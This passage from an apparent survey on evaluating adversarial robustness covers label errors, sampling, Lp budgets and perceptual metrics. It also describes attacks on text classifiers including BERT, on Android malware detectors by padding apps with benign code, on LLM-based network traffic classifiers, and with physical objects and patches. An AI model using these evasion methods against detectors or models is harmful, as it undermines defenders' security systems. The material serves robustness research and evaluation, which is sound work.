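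Requiring the model's original prediction to match the label happens to exclude many mislabeled images. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog" and the model predicts "cat", the prediction counts as a mistake and the image is not eligible. A mislabeled image stays eligible only if the model predicts the same wrong label. An attack that then changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" counts as a success, even though it has corrected the model.

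Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 images have wrong labels and that A repeats the wrong label on 10 of them. Those 10 hardly affect a success rate based on 460 flipped answers, but they could matter much more for a robust model on which the attack succeeds only 20 times. The wrong labels are also a problem for robust accuracy, because a perfect classifier would disagree with all 60 and could score at most 94% even without an attack.

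Wrong labels can also affect which model looks better. With corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if the proportion of originally mislabelled images rises by 6%. That result is about ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy depends on the same labels.

*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes wrong labels from missing ones, where a picture shows objects of several classes but has a label for only one. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog and its label is "cat", an attack that changes the model's answer to "dog" counts as a success, even though the picture does show a dog. Such an image can pass the correctness test, because the model may answer "cat" before the attack.

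The obvious remedy is to check the labels before the attack. *SCOOTER* used 2,966 ImageNet images, selected using labels that another team had reworked. One transfer attack fooled the target network on 108 of them, a success rate of 3.6%. With so few successes, a few dozen bad labels could have changed the result considerably.

### Images that are easy to attack

Attacks on large images take a lot of computing, so most studies use a sample. Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample matters. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the set, that seven networks all classified correctly. They then crafted attacks on each network and tried the altered images on the other six. The rate of successful transfer could differ by up to 12.5% between random draws of 1,000 images.

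That figure describes the extremes. Two random draws of 1,000 inputs will rarely differ by more than four or five points, so an honest random sample is less risky than the figure suggests. The figure better indicates how much someone could gain by drawing many samples and publishing the one with the best result.

Some images are consistently easier to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues added ordinary noise to the 19,025 images or changed their contrast, within the attacks' per-pixel limit. This changed at least one network's answer on 9,615 images, which they call fragile. Attacks transferred far more often from these than from the other 9,410. They suggest identifying such unsuitable images so that experimenters can avoid extreme samples. That would make comparisons between attacks steadier, but a deployed model will encounter fragile images too, and a test without them overstates the model's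 robustness. It seems better to keep them and draw the sample at random, by a rule fixed in advance.

Requiring every model to be right beforehand is also a form of selection. It removed 62% of the validation images here, and Ozbulak and colleagues describe the result as a best-case analysis, because the remaining images are not hard for any of the seven models. Any image that one weak network misclassifies is dropped for all the others. A common subset is fair for comparing the models, but the success rate on it is not a good estimate for any one of them on ordinary images.

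Shared test sets leave researchers less room to choose starting inputs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and, for ImageNet, the same 5,000 images as RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models.

### Sampling error and comparisons on the same inputs

Accuracy measured on a fair sample is still uncertain. If a proportion p comes from n randomly chosen inputs, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and an interval of about two standard errors on each side covers the true value in roughly 95% of samples. For A's robust accuracy, p is 0.46 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is 0.016 and the margin is about 3 points either way. B's 42% has about the same margin. If the two models had been tested on different random samples, the margin for the difference would be a little over 4 points, and A's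 4-point lead could easily be chance.

Testing both models on the same images can help show whether chance explains the lead, because images that both keep or both lose don't affect the difference between them. Suppose A and B both keep the same 360 images, A alone keeps another 100, and B alone keeps another 60. The lead is still 4 points, but its uncertainty falls to about 2.5 points, so chance is no longer a good explanation. If the models agreed on fewer images, the uncertainty would fall less or not at all.

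The same applies to comparisons between attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) run all the attacks on a given model on the same correctly classified images. These were 9,497 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for one network and 9,478 for another. To estimate the uncertainty of a difference between two attacks, they resample the images 2,000 times, keeping both attacks' results on each image together. In one comparison on 4,750 images, two ways of enforcing a limit gave success rates 45.5 percentage points apart, with a 95% interval from 44.1 to 46.9.

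Small samples can't support comparisons this fine. Xu and colleagues used the first 100 correctly classified images from each data set because some of their attacks took a lot of computation. A success rate of 46% on 100 images is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Several of their attacks succeeded on all 100, and the simple formula wrongly gives these an uncertainty of zero. The Wilson interval, which Shirian and colleagues use for success rates, avoids this error. For 100 successes out of 100, it runs from about 96% to 100%.

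Using 100 correctly classified seeds also affects what "accuracy" means in their results. One attack succeeded on 89% of the ImageNet seeds, so the undefended network's accuracy under attack appears as 11%. But this network classifies only about 68% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. If the seeds are typical of the images it gets right, its robust accuracy over the whole set is 0.68 × 0.11, or about 7.5%.

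### Models that may decline to answer

Some systems can reject an input instead of labelling it. The detector that Xu and colleagues built compares a network's output for an image with its outputs for copies that have fewer colours or some blurring, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. When attacks were crafted without knowledge of the detector, it caught 98% of attacked images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It wrongly rejected around 5% of legitimate images.

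A rejection is neither a correct label nor a wrong one, so anyone using the earlier formulas has to decide how to count it. Suppose a detector added to model A rejects 46 of the 920 unaltered images that A gets right, leaving 874 eligible images. Under attack, A labels 434 of these correctly and 240 wrongly, and the detector rejects 200. If only an accepted wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, the success rate is 240/874, or 27%. If a rejection also counts, it is 440/874, or 50%. Robust accuracy is 63% if rejecting an attacked image counts as a correct response, and 43% if it doesn't.

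The right choice depends on what happens when the system rejects an input. If a malware filter blocks every suspicious file, rejecting the attacker's file stops the attack. Xu and colleagues also mention a drone that returns to base when it detects an attack. An attacker who only wanted to end the flight would have succeeded.

Wrongly rejecting an unaltered input should count against the model, whichever rule applies to attacked inputs. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

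## Limits on numerical changes

For inputs that are lists of numbers, such as images and sound, a cap on the size of the perturbation usually defines the allowed set S(x). The several ways to measure that size permit very different changes.

### Four measures of size

Write δ₁, …, δₙ for the changes that a perturbation δ makes to the n numbers in the input. The usual measures belong to one family, the Lp distances:

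‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

| Measure | Formula | In words | What a small budget permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | how many numbers change | a few changes of any size |
| L1 | \|δ₁\| + … + \|δₙ\| | total change | a fixed total, split in any way |
| L2 | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | Euclidean distance | many small changes or very few large ones |
| L∞ | max \|δᵢ\| | largest single change | changes everywhere, but no large ones |

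L0 does not come from the formula, and *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) notes that it isn't a norm in the mathematical sense. Doubling every change doubles a true norm but leaves L0 the same. In colour images, where each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, L0 can count either pixels or individual values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs, so an L0 budget of 10 allows up to 30 changed values.

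The altered input must also stay in its valid range. For images, each value must usually lie between 0 and 1, so a pure white pixel cannot get brighter. Under an L∞ budget of ε, a value xᵢ can therefore move only between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε).

The valid range also limits how large a sensible budget can be. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. The attack in that paper must have failed to find many adversarial examples.

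### Converting one budget into another

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values. If an attack changes every value by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has an L2 size of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 and an L1 size of 8/255 × 3072 ≈ 96. An attack that turns a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives almost the same L2 size, √3 ≈ 1.73, but an L1 size of only 3.

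| | Every value changes by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (counting values) | 3,072 | 3 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size under L2, but the faint change to the whole picture is 32 times larger under L1, and the single-pixel change is 32 times larger under L∞. Comparing the numbers alone therefore doesn't show whether a budget of 1.74 under one measure is looser or tighter than a budget of 0.031 under another.

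Some guarantees do carry over. For any perturbation,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

On CIFAR-10, a model that withstands every L2 change up to 1.74 also withstands every L∞ change up to 8/255, because those changes all fall within the L2 limit. Withstanding every L∞ change up to 8/255 only guarantees that the model withstands L2 changes up to 0.031, a limit 55 times smaller than 1.74.

This may explain two claims cited in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) that seem to conflict. The survey cites a finding that defences against attacks under one Lp distance fail against attacks under another, and a claim that defences against L2 attacks can protect under other distances. Both can be true, depending on the budgets.

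Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack on a defence should stay within the limit the defenders stated. If the defenders claim robustness to L2 changes up to 1.5, adversarial examples made with L∞ changes below 0.1 are worth knowing about but do not refute the claim, because such a change to a CIFAR-10 picture can have an L2 size of about 5.5.

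L1 and L2 sizes also grow with the size of the image. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 16 and an L1 size of more than 8,400. One remedy is to average over the values. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, includes the mean absolute change and the mean squared change among its measures. But a mean budget can be mistaken for a total one. An L1 budget of 4 and a mean L1 budget of 4/255 look alike, yet on CIFAR-10 the mean budget allows a total change of 48, twelve times as much.

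### Where 8/255 comes from

Researchers choose these limits mostly from habit. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, without deriving either number. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, keeps 8/255 for most of its data sets because earlier work used it. It lowers the limit to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, partly to avoid changing the images' true labels.

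*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used Lp distances between pixels in attacks. About half of the 27 followed other papers in doing so, a fifth assumed without evidence that the distances match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that 16/255 had become the usual limit for ImageNet and argues that it is too large. At that limit, an attack on a photograph of a bobsled erased the kerb beside it and added faint images to the white background.

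*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets higher thresholds, claiming that changes to CIFAR-10 pictures become visible only beyond 16/255 and stop people from recognizing the class only beyond 30/255. It illustrates both thresholds with examples. But Bartoldson and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found hundreds of CIFAR-10 images that people could no longer label correctly at 8/255. A threshold that holds for most pictures can still fail for those on which an attack succeeds, because attacks on robust networks succeed mainly where the picture has become unclear.

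People can notice much smaller changes if they are looking for them. Sen and colleagues asked participants to increase a perturbation step by step until a photograph looked just noticeably different. For a fast gradient sign pattern on a panda photograph, the median total change at that point works out to about 4/255 per value, half the usual budget. Participants could return to the original at any time, which makes changes easier to notice. Still, "small" describes 8/255 better than "invisible", and the human survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* uses a change of that size as its example of a highly perturbed image.

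### One budget, or the whole curve

If a budget is mostly a convention, a success rate measured only at that budget gives little information about smaller or larger ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting success and accuracy against the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this for an MNIST model trained to resist changes up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. A plot can also show that one model is more accurate at small budgets and another at larger ones. For example, one might have 60% accuracy at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while another has 50% and 40%.

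The curve is also a check on the attack. A larger budget keeps every option that a smaller one allowed, so if measured success falls as the budget grows, the search is at fault. With no budget at all, the attack should reach 100%, because it can simply turn the picture into one of another class. (By then the changed answer may well be correct, so this tests the search and not the model.)

The curve also connects the two search problems from the start of this report. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on x. The smallest-change problem is to find r(x), while a perfect fixed-budget search with budget ε succeeds exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. One smallest-change search per image is therefore enough to draw the whole curve, by sorting the sizes and counting how many are within each budget. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each budget, although a binary search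 on each image saves some of these runs.

A smallest-change study often reports only the mean or median size, which can hide how much the sizes vary between images. Suppose the smallest change that makes one model err is 1/255 for half the images and 15/255 for the rest, while for another model it is 8/255 for every image. The mean is 8/255 for both, but at a budget of 4/255 the first model can be made to err on half the images and the second on none. Searches may also miss the smallest change, so the sizes they find may be larger than r(x).

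### How an L1 attack spends its budget

An L1 budget limits the total change but not how that change is spread across the values. With a budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can change four values from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 by about a third of 1/255. The L2 size of the change is 2 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

L1 attacks tend to make a few large changes. Shirian and colleagues tested whether they need to. They kept the L1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any single value, so a perturbation had to satisfy three conditions at once:

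‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

They ran three attacks on six ordinary image classifiers, for 18 settings in all, with B = 4 for the small CIFAR pictures and B = 20 for ImageNet. In each setting they tried caps on the largest single change, from 64/255 down to 2/255, to find the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. That cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 settings. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, and the largest single change fell by a median of about 80%.

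The selection rule guaranteed at least 95%, so the 97% figure is less informative than it looks. The tightness of the caps is the stronger finding. Many successful L1 attacks change some values by a third or more of the full range, yet attacks succeed nearly as often when no value may change by more than an eighth of the range.

To rule out the possibility that the capped attacks simply made smaller changes overall, the team took successful capped perturbations and reran the uncapped attack on the same images with exactly the same total change (L1 size). They also computed an "effective support", ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by equal amounts. For one attack on ImageNet, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective support from 215 values to 1,770. Both kinds of perturbation nearly always fooled the network, and their L1 size alone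 would not distinguish them.

The cap has to apply during the search. The obvious shortcut is to run an ordinary L1 attack and then clip any change that is too large, but this worked badly on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Success after clipping the finished perturbation | Success with the cap enforced during the search | Loss from clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 47% | about 92% | 45 points |
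| FMN-L1 | 4% | about 92% | 88 points |

Clipping leaves part of the allowed total change unused. If an attack uses its 4 units on eight changes of 0.5, clipping each to 16/255 reduces the total to about 0.5. A search that enforces the cap at every step (by projection, covered in the section on crafting) can use the other 3.5 units to change other values. Clipping probably weakens FMN-L1 more because FMN-L1 looks for the smallest change, so its results are close to the decision boundary and even slight clipping can push them back across it. Someone who tested a capped limit by clipping FMN-L1's output would conclude that the network was almost perfectly robust.

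The uncapped search used as the baseline also misses some adversarial examples. On one ImageNet model, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. "Share of success retained" therefore compares two imperfect searches. On another ImageNet model, running both searches five times instead of once narrowed a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

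Results varied more among adversarially trained models. On two models trained to resist L∞ changes, none of the caps kept 95% of APGD-L1's success. This makes sense if training had removed most of their weakness to small, widespread changes but not their weakness to a few large ones.

An attack's success depends on where the changes go as well as how large they are. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, attacked ten robust models with a mean L1 budget of 4/255 and caps that varied by location around 12/255. They steered the search towards locations where the score for the correct label was most sensitive to change. Their attack's success rate was 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher than that of the best comparable attack under the same limits. An adapted version of APGD-L1 was still stronger in a separate comparison, so the steering mainly helps attacks that weren't designed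 for L1 budgets.

### Distances and human perception

The standard objection to all these measures is that they match human vision poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift can produce a large Lp distance even though people barely notice it, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the Lp distance is small. In an extreme case, moving a picture of one-pixel-wide vertical black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount, but it still looks like the same stripes.

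Sen and colleagues designed a test that could rule out every Lp distance as a predictor of when people notice a change. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and kept the answers of 42 of the 68 participants after attention checks. If a pattern changes s values by the same amount a, its Lp size is a · s^(1/p). If an Lp distance predicted what people notice, two patterns with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat photograph, the team changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62/255 and the changes around the eyes at 37/255. No choice of p can account for that difference. The L3 distance fit the answers best of all the measures they tried, but it still varied a lot between patterns.

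How much this matters depends on what the budget is for. If the budget is meant only to preserve the original label, the result is a weak objection, because a person who notices a change may still give that label. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that an attack would escape a human inspector, although a real inspector may not have the original for comparison. Carlini and colleagues accept that Lp limits match real threats badly, but defend them as precise enough for systematic work. A later section discusses whether attackers respect any such limit.

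Several perceptual distances could replace Lp. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues tested fifteen candidates against human ratings of attacked images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). Structural similarity (SSIM), a well-known measure, compares brightness, contrast and local structure. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal activations that the two images produce in a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) allows any x' whose LPIPS distance from x is at most ε.

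LPIPS gives a more sensible scale for some everyday changes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255. That is about the same as the 0.074 produced by cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 produced by saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG. The paper does not claim the attack is invisible, because people who look closely can see it on a minority of images.

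Sen and colleagues also rejected two perceptual distances, SSIM and one based on the last hidden layer of the network Inception V3. On the macaw, just-noticeable attack patterns had a median network distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots that were equally noticeable. But the researchers had crafted the attacks against Inception V3 itself, so large changes inside that network are expected. The result is a good reason not to measure an attack with the network it targets, but weaker evidence against network-based distances in general.

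A separate network does not remove the problem, because it can have adversarial examples too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with cases where people and the metrics agree on which of two images is closer to a reference. Imperceptible changes often reversed which image the metrics rated closer, but not which one people chose. An attacker limited by an LPIPS budget would instead want a visible change that scores as small, but a metric whose rankings are this easy to reverse is still a risky basis for a limit.

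Perceptual budgets are also harder to state. Anyone can check an L∞ budget by subtracting one image from the other, but an LPIPS budget is hard to interpret without knowing the exact network and weights used. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) has a person judge similarity during the search instead of using a formula, and reports that the search converges in a few iterations. This measures perception directly, but it would be slow for a test set of 10,000 images, and another person might judge the same images differently.

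## Limits on changes to text, programs and physical objects

A cap on numerical change suits image files because any nearby list of numbers in the valid range is also an image. It suits text, programs and physical objects less well. Adding 0.03 to the word "film" has no meaning, and a program with a few altered bytes may no longer run. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls the sign but not the camera, the light or the viewing angle, which also affect the numbers that reach the model. For such inputs, the allowed set S(x) is usually defined by a list of conditions, some of which are hard to check.

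### Text

Readers who see two different sentences can always tell them apart, so an attack on text can't rely on invisible changes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort the conditions that such attacks try to meet into four groups, which they illustrate with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Condition | Possible check | A change that breaks it |
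|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | similarity score, or human ratings | "a winter's day" |
| Correct grammar | grammar checker | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlapping characters | edit distance | many misspellings at once |
| No sign of tampering | people guess which texts are altered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The purpose of the attack determines which conditions apply. A plagiarist needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document may not mind visible changes. A change that preserves the meaning of a text can still change its correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can do this if the model has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

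Some attacks misspell words so that people still recognise them but the model does not. The natural limit on such changes is an edit distance such as the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. This distance is easy to check, but it measures changes in meaning poorly, since one edit turns "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing".

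Other attacks replace words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. They typically discard a replacement if either of two similarity scores is too low. One score compares the old word with the new one, and the other compares the whole text before and after. Both scores compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model uses to represent words or sentences. The score is higher the closer two embeddings are in direction, and it reaches 1 when the directions are identical. The attacker chooses the minimum scores, and a low minimum allows words that are hardly synonyms.

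An attack can succeed by adding one letter. A classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as a negative review, but labelled it positive after "film" became "films".

### How published text attacks fared with human judges

Morris and colleagues examined two word-substitution attacks, GeneticAttack (2018) and TextFooler (2019). *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which introduced GeneticAttack, reports that human evaluators classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues thought evaluators should not be asked about similarity, because two sentences can look similar and mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average rating of at least 4.

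| | GeneticAttack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating for preserved meaning | 2.70 | 3.28 |
| Altered texts with more grammatical errors than the original | 32% | 50% |
| How often people correctly judged a text real or altered (guessing gives 50%) | not tested | 69.2% |

Both attacks therefore failed to preserve meaning well enough on average, although we can't tell from a mean rating what share of the changes failed. In one case, TextFooler changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the model's answer changed from positive to negative. Since "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, the new answer may well be correct.

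Still, preserving a text's meaning is a stricter condition than preserving its label. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" ruins the sentence but doesn't turn praise into criticism. People could therefore classify GeneticAttack's texts correctly, as its creators reported, and also deny that the changes kept the meaning. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), another evaluation of text attacks, did consider labels and found that most attacks fool the classifiers but often make the language unnatural and fail to preserve the original label properly.

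Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The attack then succeeded far less often against BERT, a language model fine-tuned for each task.

| Task | Success with original checks | Success with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
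| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same task on more varied text (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Mean ratings for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review tasks. People's accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8% on the single sentences.

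The attack's original success came mostly from loose synonyms, with little contribution from grammatical errors. Removing only the word-similarity threshold raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

A weak search probably doesn't explain the low success under strict checks. On the single sentences, under the same checks, GeneticAttack's search sent the model about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's but succeeded only slightly more often (12.0% compared with 10.6%). GeneticAttack's search was also better under the original checks, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its more lenient conditions. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't cover attacks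 that rewrite whole sentences. Thresholds this strict probably also reject some harmless swaps, so models may be somewhat more vulnerable to synonym swaps than the table shows.

### Programs

A malware detector usually classifies a program using a list of features computed from it. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, records whether an app contains each of many items, such as a permission or a web address. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs. A search in feature space may find a list that the detector classifies as harmless, but the attacker then needs a working program with those features.

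When an attack alters a program's list of features, there may be no real program that matches the new list. Suppose a detector uses three features: the number of functions in a program, their total length and their mean length. A program has 10 functions with a total of 2,000 lines, so the mean is 200. An attack fools the detector by raising the mean to 210 without changing the other two features. The change is small, but 10 functions with a mean of 210 lines have 2,100 lines in total, so no real program matches the altered list. A search that lets features take any numerical value can also return impossible ones, such as 10.3 functions or half a permission.

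Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real objects:

- Available transformations. The attacker states which edits are possible, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved behaviour. The altered program must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so they require the altered program to pass a chosen set of tests.
- Plausibility. The result must look genuine to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to establish.
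- Survival of preprocessing. The attack must withstand routine steps such as deleting code that never runs, filtering noise from a recording or compressing an image.

The last condition exposes a weakness in an earlier attack on Android malware detectors. The attack added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and components. This left the app's behaviour unchanged, but a defender could detect the unused permissions and remove them. The formal version of the condition seems too strict outside software, because it requires preprocessing to leave the altered object exactly as it was, and compression changes nearly every image. For images and sound, it would make more sense to require that the model still errs after preprocessing.

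Meeting these conditions often changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. For example, an added call to a system function may need valid parameters and imported code, which add features of their own. If x is the original feature list and δ is the intended change, the finished program has the features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. The side effects can help or hurt the attack, and the attacker generally can't compute them in advance because the same piece of code may have different side effects in different programs.

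Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if a successful attack exists in feature space, under feature limits that reflect how real objects can be changed. The reverse does not hold, because the attacker may have no way to produce the required features. An ordinary budget ε represents these limits badly, because it admits feature lists that match no program, such as the one with the impossible mean, and excludes working programs that differ from the original in many features. A detector could resist every change within the budget and still miss malware padded with a large amount of harmless code.

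Their own attack shows that such padding is practical. With full knowledge of the detector, they copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, to avoid disturbing the malicious part. In tests on a data set of about 170,000 apps, the altered malware evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that forces attackers to change more features. Each altered app took a few minutes to produce on average.

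### Network traffic

Researchers still apply plain numerical budgets to security data. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, let an attack change every feature of a phishing website or a network connection by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They concede that attackers may be unable to change all the features independently, and call their budget a realistic upper bound on what attackers can do. But it doesn't bound an attacker who can change one feature by a full standard deviation. Their iterative attack took only ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from where it started. This probably explains why it did less damage than a single step of 0.3. They attribute that result to how the budget and feature scaling interact.

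Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, first asks which features an attacker can change. The attacker in this study controls the sending computer, and so directly sets features such as the number of bytes and packets sent. The attacker can influence other features, such as connection rates, through sustained changes in behaviour, but the remote computer and the network determine response times and the number of bytes returned.

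| Data set | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

On four of the five data sets, the attacker directly controls fewer than half of the features. Li's attacks change only those features, each by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Li crafted the changes on a substitute model and tested them on language models that read the features as text and name the type of traffic. The main attack turned an average of 29% to 69% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the data set. Transfer attacks succeeded on 39% to 78% of malicious traffic. Those figures probably overstate evasion, since they appear to include malicious traffic that the model assigned to the wrong category of attack, which would still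 raise an alarm.

Holding the other features fixed can make the altered values inconsistent. Sending more packets in the same time raises the packet rate, but the method can change the packet count without changing the rate. Li acknowledges that the method does not enforce such dependencies, require whole-number values or ensure that the altered traffic still works as an attack. The reported rate of zero constraint violations means only that the program did not change the frozen features.

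Li tested the effect of rounding on NSL-KDD, where 17 of the controllable features are whole numbers. Rounding made no measurable difference at a budget of 0.01, but reduced the success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22–26% at 0.15 and above.

On NSL-KDD, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.50 increased average success against the language models surprisingly little, from 27% to 29%. Language models may change their answers after almost any small change to the numbers in a prompt, so random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison.

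### Objects and sounds

An attacker who alters an object has to fool the model in many different pictures of it. Changes crafted for one exact image often stop working after a slight shift or rotation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore included the viewing conditions in the search, a method they call expectation over transformation. Let x be the surface pattern of an object and t a random set of conditions, including angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, so that t(x) is the picture that reaches the model. The search looks for a pattern x' that solves

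max over x' of the average over t of log P(target label | t(x')),

subject to the average over t of d(t(x'), t(x)) staying below ε.

At each step, the program draws a fresh sample of conditions, computes how the pattern should change to raise the target's score in each picture, and changes the pattern in the average direction. The distance d compares the pictures rather than the patterns, because a change on the underside of an object matters little if the underside rarely appears in pictures. In practice, the method replaced the hard limit with a penalty on visible difference, so the changes to the objects had no fixed limit.

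| | Altered examples | Views of each | Average share of views given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% |
| 3D models, simulated | 200 | 100 | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% |

The classifier correctly identified the altered turtle in only 2% of photographs and the altered baseball in 10%, although it always recognised unaltered prints. These are strong results for two objects, but 100 photographs of one turtle are little evidence of how many other objects the method would work on. Making the change effective across a wider range of viewing conditions also generally requires making it more visible.

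*SAIPAS* applies the same idea to radar images taken from an unknown angle. The attacker can only choose where to put a given set of metal reflectors and which way they face. In simulation, an attack with four reflectors and full knowledge of the model fooled it 69.1% of the time. According to the paper, nobody has yet physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a radar system.

Sound recordings are lists of numbers, so a digital attack can use an L∞ cap on the waveform, as Hussain and colleagues did for their altered soundtracks. Because such a cap doesn't show how audible a change is, they also compared the strength of the original sound with that of the added noise. They describe ratios above 0 decibels as low distortion. That threshold is lenient, because at 0 decibels the noise is as strong as the original. They added the noise directly to the sound data. An attack through a loudspeaker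 must also work despite echoes and background noise, as attacks did in earlier work they cite.

### Patches

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that a change be faint. The attack replaces part of the picture with a patch whose pixels can take any value. The limit is the patch's area, so it resembles an L0 budget whose changed pixels must all lie together. The search averages over photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so one patch can be used in scenes the attacker has never seen. In a demonstration, a network classified a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

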